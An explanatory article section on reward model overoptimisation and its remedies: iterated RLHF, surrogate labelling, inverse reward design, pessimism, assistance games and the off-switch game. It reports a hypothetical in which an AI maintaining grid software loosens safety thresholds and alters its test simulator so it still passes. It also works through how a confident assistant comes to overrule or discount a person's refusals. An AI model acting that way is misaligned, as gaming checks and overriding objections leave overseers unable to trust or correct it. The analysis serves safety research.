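Later work found the same pattern with other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as DPO that train no separate reward model, and found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted them well. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The chatbot apologised so persistently that training collapsed.

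### More comparisons and fresh comparisons

Developers can collect new comparisons of the optimised chatbot's answers, retrain the reward model and repeat the optimisation. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of this with small models and simulated labels. In the first round, a chatbot that moved far from its starting point ended with a negative gold score, but by the fourth round the score stayed positive at the same distance. The improvements levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained with every method they tested.

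The best approach was to pool the comparisons from every round and restart each time from the original chatbot. When the researchers instead continued from the latest version, a badly over-optimised chatbot didn't recover, even with a better reward model.

Collecting more comparisons at the start also brings diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on how much M comparisons can improve a chatbot that stays within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of K from the original:

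gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. Even with p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the part of the limit that depends on data from 3.8σ to only 5.2σ. The formula also suggests optimising no further than K = ln(1 + 2pM), because moving further from the original chatbot can't raise the limit but still gives errors in the reward model more influence.

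In experiments with labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the best gain rose roughly with the square root of ln M. When the labels were noisy, ln M without the square root sometimes fitted slightly better, so the diminishing returns are better established than the exact curve. The proof assumes that the comparisons reflect the true reward, apart from random noise. It therefore describes the returns to collecting more data from unbiased raters. If the raters shared a bias, the gain would be smaller still.

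### When a low error is enough

A reward model can have a very small average error on a sample of typical answers and still be unsafe to optimise. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) show why in *How to post-train on a surrogate*. They consider an AI judge that is accurate on typical answers but overrates a few rare bad ones.

Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers are bad. They are worth −1, but the judge scores them 1. All other answers are worth 0, and the judge scores them correctly. The average squared error is only 0.01 × 2² = 0.04. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(s × score), then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. The value of s determines how far the chatbot may move from its original behaviour.

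Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that

loss ≤ (s / 2) × C × V,

where V is the variance of the judge's errors on the labelled sample. C measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which training could make any answer more common than it was in that sample, whether training used the judge's scores, the true ones or any mixture of the two. The loss includes a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot, so it can exceed 1 here.

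| Strength s | Bad answers after training | Largest loss the theorem allows | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 60% | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 20 | 1.45 |

Every row uses the same judge, with the same error on typical answers. A low error on those answers therefore guarantees good behaviour only if the optimisation is weak or the labelled sample already contains many answers like those the optimised chatbot will give.

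Dandapanthula and colleagues propose instead that people label answers sampled from a chatbot already optimised against the uncorrected judge, with extra weight on its rarer answers. Suppose the 1% consists of 1,000 different bad answers, and each human label corrects the judge on only one of them. At s = 10, even 180,000 labels on the original chatbot's answers would almost certainly leave the retrained chatbot giving bad answers most of the time. About 20,000 labels on answers chosen by the proposed method would very probably be enough to find every bad answer.

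Their method also reduced the problem in experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy, where labelling typical answers had not. But its guarantee assumes that the judge's scores are already fairly close to the truth, which they admit developers usually can't verify. It also treats the human labels as correct, so if the experts share the judge's mistake, their labels will confirm it.

### How much information a safe objective needs

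*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines what happens as the optimiser becomes extremely capable. In its example, a company uses an AI system to maintain the software for a power grid and rewards it for few outages and for passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes, and a less capable system couldn't have made either change.

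They prove that, under certain assumptions, a fixed objective based only on outcomes must contain at least

D / q

bits of information about what people want, or a sufficiently capable system will produce results below a chosen safety threshold. Here q is the best chance, averaged over possible environments, that the system could bring about any one particular outcome. D grows as outcomes that people would accept become rarer. If the threshold is 0.5 and optimising an unrelated objective would achieve about 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. With q at one in a million, the objective needs 2.3 million bits. A comparison supplies at most one bit, so that means at least 2.3 million comparisons.

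That number is large but not out of reach. Marklund and colleagues think acceptable outcomes are far rarer than in this example, which would make the true requirement prohibitive. Their theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about any other, but someone who objects to a blackout on Monday will presumably object to one on Tuesday. They extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with the same value and argue that the requirement would still be very large. That argument depends on each group being nearly as hard to bring about as a single outcome, which seems doubtful for a group as broad as "no blackout this year".

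### Staying close to known behaviour

Developers can limit how far a system moves from its original behaviour without knowing which scores are wrong. They can stop training early or subtract a penalty that grows with the distance from the original chatbot. In the example with the AI judge, lowering s from 10 to 1 cuts the share of bad answers from 99.6% to 2.7%.

Marklund and colleagues prove that even a crude objective can improve on an uninformed policy if the optimisation is weak enough. But a system kept close to familiar behaviour can't find very different solutions, even when they would be much better. In Gao's experiments, penalising distance from the original chatbot worked no better than stopping early, because the gold score at any given distance was the same with or without the penalty.

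### Keeping several utility functions in play

A system can also treat its utility function as an estimate. The 2017 paper *Inverse Reward Design* introduces a method that treats the reward function a designer wrote as evidence about the one she wanted. In the paper's example, a designer writes a reward function for a robot and forgets to mention lava, because there is none where she tests it. A robot that takes her function literally will later drive into lava.

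In inverse reward design, the robot infers which true reward functions would have led Alice to write the one she did. A function that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour in her lava-free tests, so the robot can't rule it out. The result is a probability distribution over reward functions, with particular uncertainty about lava. The method assumes that her function worked reasonably well in the tests, which *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) makes explicit.

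A robot can be uncertain about its reward function and still take risks. Suppose a shortcut through the lava gains 6 points of reward, and the robot assigns equal probability to a lava penalty of 0 or 10. The expected gain is 6 − 5 = 1, so a robot that maximises expected reward will take the shortcut. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) points out that maximising expected reward is the same as planning with the average reward function, which ignores the uncertainty. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes alternatives such as maximising the worst case. The worst case for the shortcut is 6 − 10 = −4, so a robot using this rule goes round. But if the list of possible reward functions is long enough, almost any action will score very badly under one of them, and a robot that considers only the worst case may do nothing useful.

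A similar idea for reward models is pessimism, which lowers the scores of options with little data. An option scored 2, give or take 0.2, then beats one scored 3, give or take 2. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), ordinary optimisation is guaranteed to work only if the data cover every policy the system might choose, while pessimism needs good coverage of just one good policy. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proves a guarantee of this kind for chatbots, assuming the reward model can represent the true reward.

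Pessimism protects against gaps in the data but not against a bias that raters share. In the example with 100 options, the 25 raters agree closely about the options with jargon. Those options' scores would have little uncertainty, so a pessimistic system would still choose an option with jargon.

### Asking before acting

In an assistance game, a person and an AI system share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is, so the system has to learn it from what the person does and says. Earlier work used small examples with around ten possible goals, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) used an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

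A system in an assistance game can ask the user what she wants, so unlike the robot at the lava, it has a reason to act on its uncertainty even if it only maximises expected reward. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) subtracts the user's effort in reading and answering each question from the value of asking it. Suppose an assistant is 60% sure that a client wants a certain flight. Booking it is worth 10 if she does and −10 if she doesn't. Booking at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the effort of answering a question counts as −1, asking first and booking only if she says yes has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. With these values, the assistant should book without asking only if it is at least 90% sure.

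The same reasoning applies to switching a system off. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) summarises the off-switch game, in which a robot that is uncertain about a person's utility has a reason to leave the switch working, because the person's decision to use it gives the robot information about that utility. People also make mistakes, so *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models the person as deciding with a noisy version of their own utility. In the flight example, suppose the client wrongly accepts or cancels a booking with probability e. Leaving the decision to her is better than booking regardless only if e is smaller than the assistant's chance of being wrong. An assistant that is 60% confident should therefore leave the decision to her if she is wrong less than 40% of the time, while one that is 99% confident should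 overrule her if she is wrong more than 1% of the time.

### When the system is confident and wrong

An assistant that reasons this way stops deferring to people once it is confident, and a wrong model of them can make it confident in the wrong utility function. As *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes, what a robot learns from one action depends on the person's whole policy, so a robot that assumes the wrong policy can misread the action.

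The woman in the earlier example prefers salad but gives in to doughnuts at the shop door. After observing ten lunches, an assistant that doesn't account for temptation puts the odds that she prefers doughnuts at 22,000 to 1. If it then offers to order her a doughnut and she says no, the odds fall only to about 1,200 to 1, because an assumed 5% error rate in her answers means that each refusal divides the odds by 19. She would have to refuse four times before the assistant favoured salad. After 100 lunches she would have to refuse 34 times, so her objections count for less as the assistant observes more of her choices.

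One reply is to give the assistant more than one model of people. Suppose it starts with a 1% chance that she prefers salad but is tempted, in which case she would buy doughnuts just as often as someone who likes them better. Watching her at lunch can't rule this out, so the odds that she prefers doughnuts will never rise above about 50 to 1, and two refusals will be enough to reverse them however many lunches it has watched. If it starts with a 10% chance of temptation, it will never be more than 82% sure, so with the same stakes as for the flight it will go on asking. But the assistant would still become overconfident if her real reason were one that nobody had thought to include.

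The assistant could also watch for answers that its model can't explain. If her refusals are mistakes that occur 5% of the time, three in a row should occur about once in 8,000 times. The assistant could take them as a sign that its model is wrong and become less confident in everything it has inferred using that model. But it will get no warning if it has stopped asking, or if the wrong model predicts her answers well.

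A third reply is to keep some controls out of the calculation, so that the assistant always obeys an instruction to stop, however sure it is. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* similarly recommends preserving ways for people to correct, redirect or stop a system. This works even if the assistant has the wrong model, but only if people notice the problem and object in time. The woman would refuse a doughnut if the assistant asked her ten steps from the shop, but at the door she would accept, and the assistant would count her answer as further evidence that she prefers doughnuts.
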